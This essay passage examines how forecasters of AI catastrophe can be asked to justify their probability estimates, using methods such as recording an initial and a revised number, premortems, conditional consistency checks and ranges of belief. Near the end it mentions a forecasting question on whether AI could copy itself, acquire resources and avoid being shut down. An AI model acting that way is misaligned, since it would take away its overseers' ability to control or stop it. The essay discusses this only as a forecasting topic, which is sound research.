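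Withholding reasons can also hide doubt. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version, which most readers did not see, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

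A requirement to state arguments should therefore let people say that some of their evidence is confidential, but it should also require more than that, because otherwise anyone could defend an estimate by hinting at secret evidence. They could describe the kind of evidence, say how much their estimate would change without it, and show it to an independent evaluator.

### Better ways to ask

The case for requiring arguments seems stronger than the case against when an estimate will guide policy. The public is entitled to a justification, and there is little evidence that forecasters of AI catastrophe have an intuitive skill that explaining their estimates could damage. But stating arguments could still distort an estimate, and nobody has shown that it makes estimates of AI catastrophe more accurate. It therefore makes sense to ask for arguments in a way that minimizes distortion and records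 their effect on the estimates.

One precaution is to ask for a number first and reasons afterwards. Suppose a forecaster privately writes down 15%, then sets out her arguments and decides that they support only 3%. If she reports both figures instead of only the second, a minister can see that the first rested on something missing from her arguments. It might be a prejudice that she was right to discard or an insight that she couldn't express, and an interviewer could try to find out which.

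This order has a drawback. In Tetlock's experiment on political issues, people who had already taken a stand and expected to defend it thought about the issue in simpler terms. The forecaster should therefore keep her first number private until she has written her arguments and settled on a second number. The organisers should also tell her at the start that they welcome revisions.

Keeping both numbers would make it possible to test, on questions that close soon, whether stating arguments helps. Suppose a forecaster typically moves from 20% to 30% after writing her reasons, and that 30% is correct. On each question, the second number beats the first by 0.30 on the Brier score if the event happens and loses by 0.10 if it doesn't, an average gain of

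0.3 × 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.02.

By a rough calculation, she would need to answer about 230 questions to have a 95% chance of her second numbers scoring better overall. One person could do that in a few years, and a group of forecasters in a few months. The result would show whether giving reasons improves forecasts on such questions. It might not apply to catastrophes, but it would be better evidence than we have now.

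A second precaution is to require forecasters to make the best case against their own estimates. Kahneman and Klein recommend a similar exercise, the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed disastrously and each member spends two minutes writing down why. A forecaster who puts catastrophe at 20% could imagine that it is 2100 and humanity is flourishing alongside very powerful AI, and explain how that happened. One who says 0.1% could imagine that a catastrophe has happened and explain how. Before revising her number, she could then explain why a catastrophe probably won't happen, as with any event she thinks rare.

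The adversarial collaboration went further by having people summarise their opponents' views to them, which makes weak objections harder to sustain. It helped the two groups understand each other but produced very little agreement. This is not necessarily a flaw in the method, because a minister who has to choose between estimates of 0.12% and 20% may learn more from an accurate account of why the groups disagree than from a compromise.

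The forecaster could also state what would change her mind and by how much. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of someone who puts existential catastrophe at 25% and considers a question about the next few years that has a 20% chance of turning out "yes". If a "yes" would lower her estimate to 6.2% and a "no" would raise it to 29.7%, her numbers are consistent, because

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%.

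If she had said that a "no" would raise it to 40%, her estimates would average 33%, and a reader who knew nothing about AI could tell she had made a mistake somewhere. Readers can make this kind of check without waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens, although consistent numbers can still be wrong.

The short-range questions can then be scored when they close, which gives forecasters some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider essential. Narayanan and Kapoor support such forecasts if the questions measure something important. They give the example of a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would match human intelligence before 2040. Forecasters put the probability at 96%, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed, but only because the question defined intelligence by performance in graduate exams.

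Even well-chosen questions may not bring people much closer on catastrophe. With the researchers, participants in the adversarial collaboration suggested about 250 questions that might explain the participants' disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Answers to several such questions might narrow it further. But a good score on them would mainly show that a forecaster understands the next few years of AI, and a minister would still have to judge how far that understanding extends to the rest of the century.

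The last choice is whether to ask for a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the main problem with AI risk is ignorance, which a single probability represents poorly. If you have seen three faces of a six-sided die and only one has a star, then between one and four of the six faces have stars. CSET would report both ends of that range, calling 1/6 the "belief" in rolling a star and 4/6 its "plausibility". A forecaster might similarly say that her evidence firmly supports a 2% risk of catastrophe and doesn't rule out 30%.

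This would tell a minister more about the state of the evidence than an estimate of 10% would. But it would also make it easy to avoid being wrong, since a forecaster could always answer "between 0 and 100%". Narayanan and Kapoor would rather drop the numbers and express concern in words, but words can hide even larger disagreements. They mention that Lina Khan, then head of the American consumer protection agency, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. They would reserve the word for estimates about a thousand times lower, so without her number, a listener might have thought she agreed with them.
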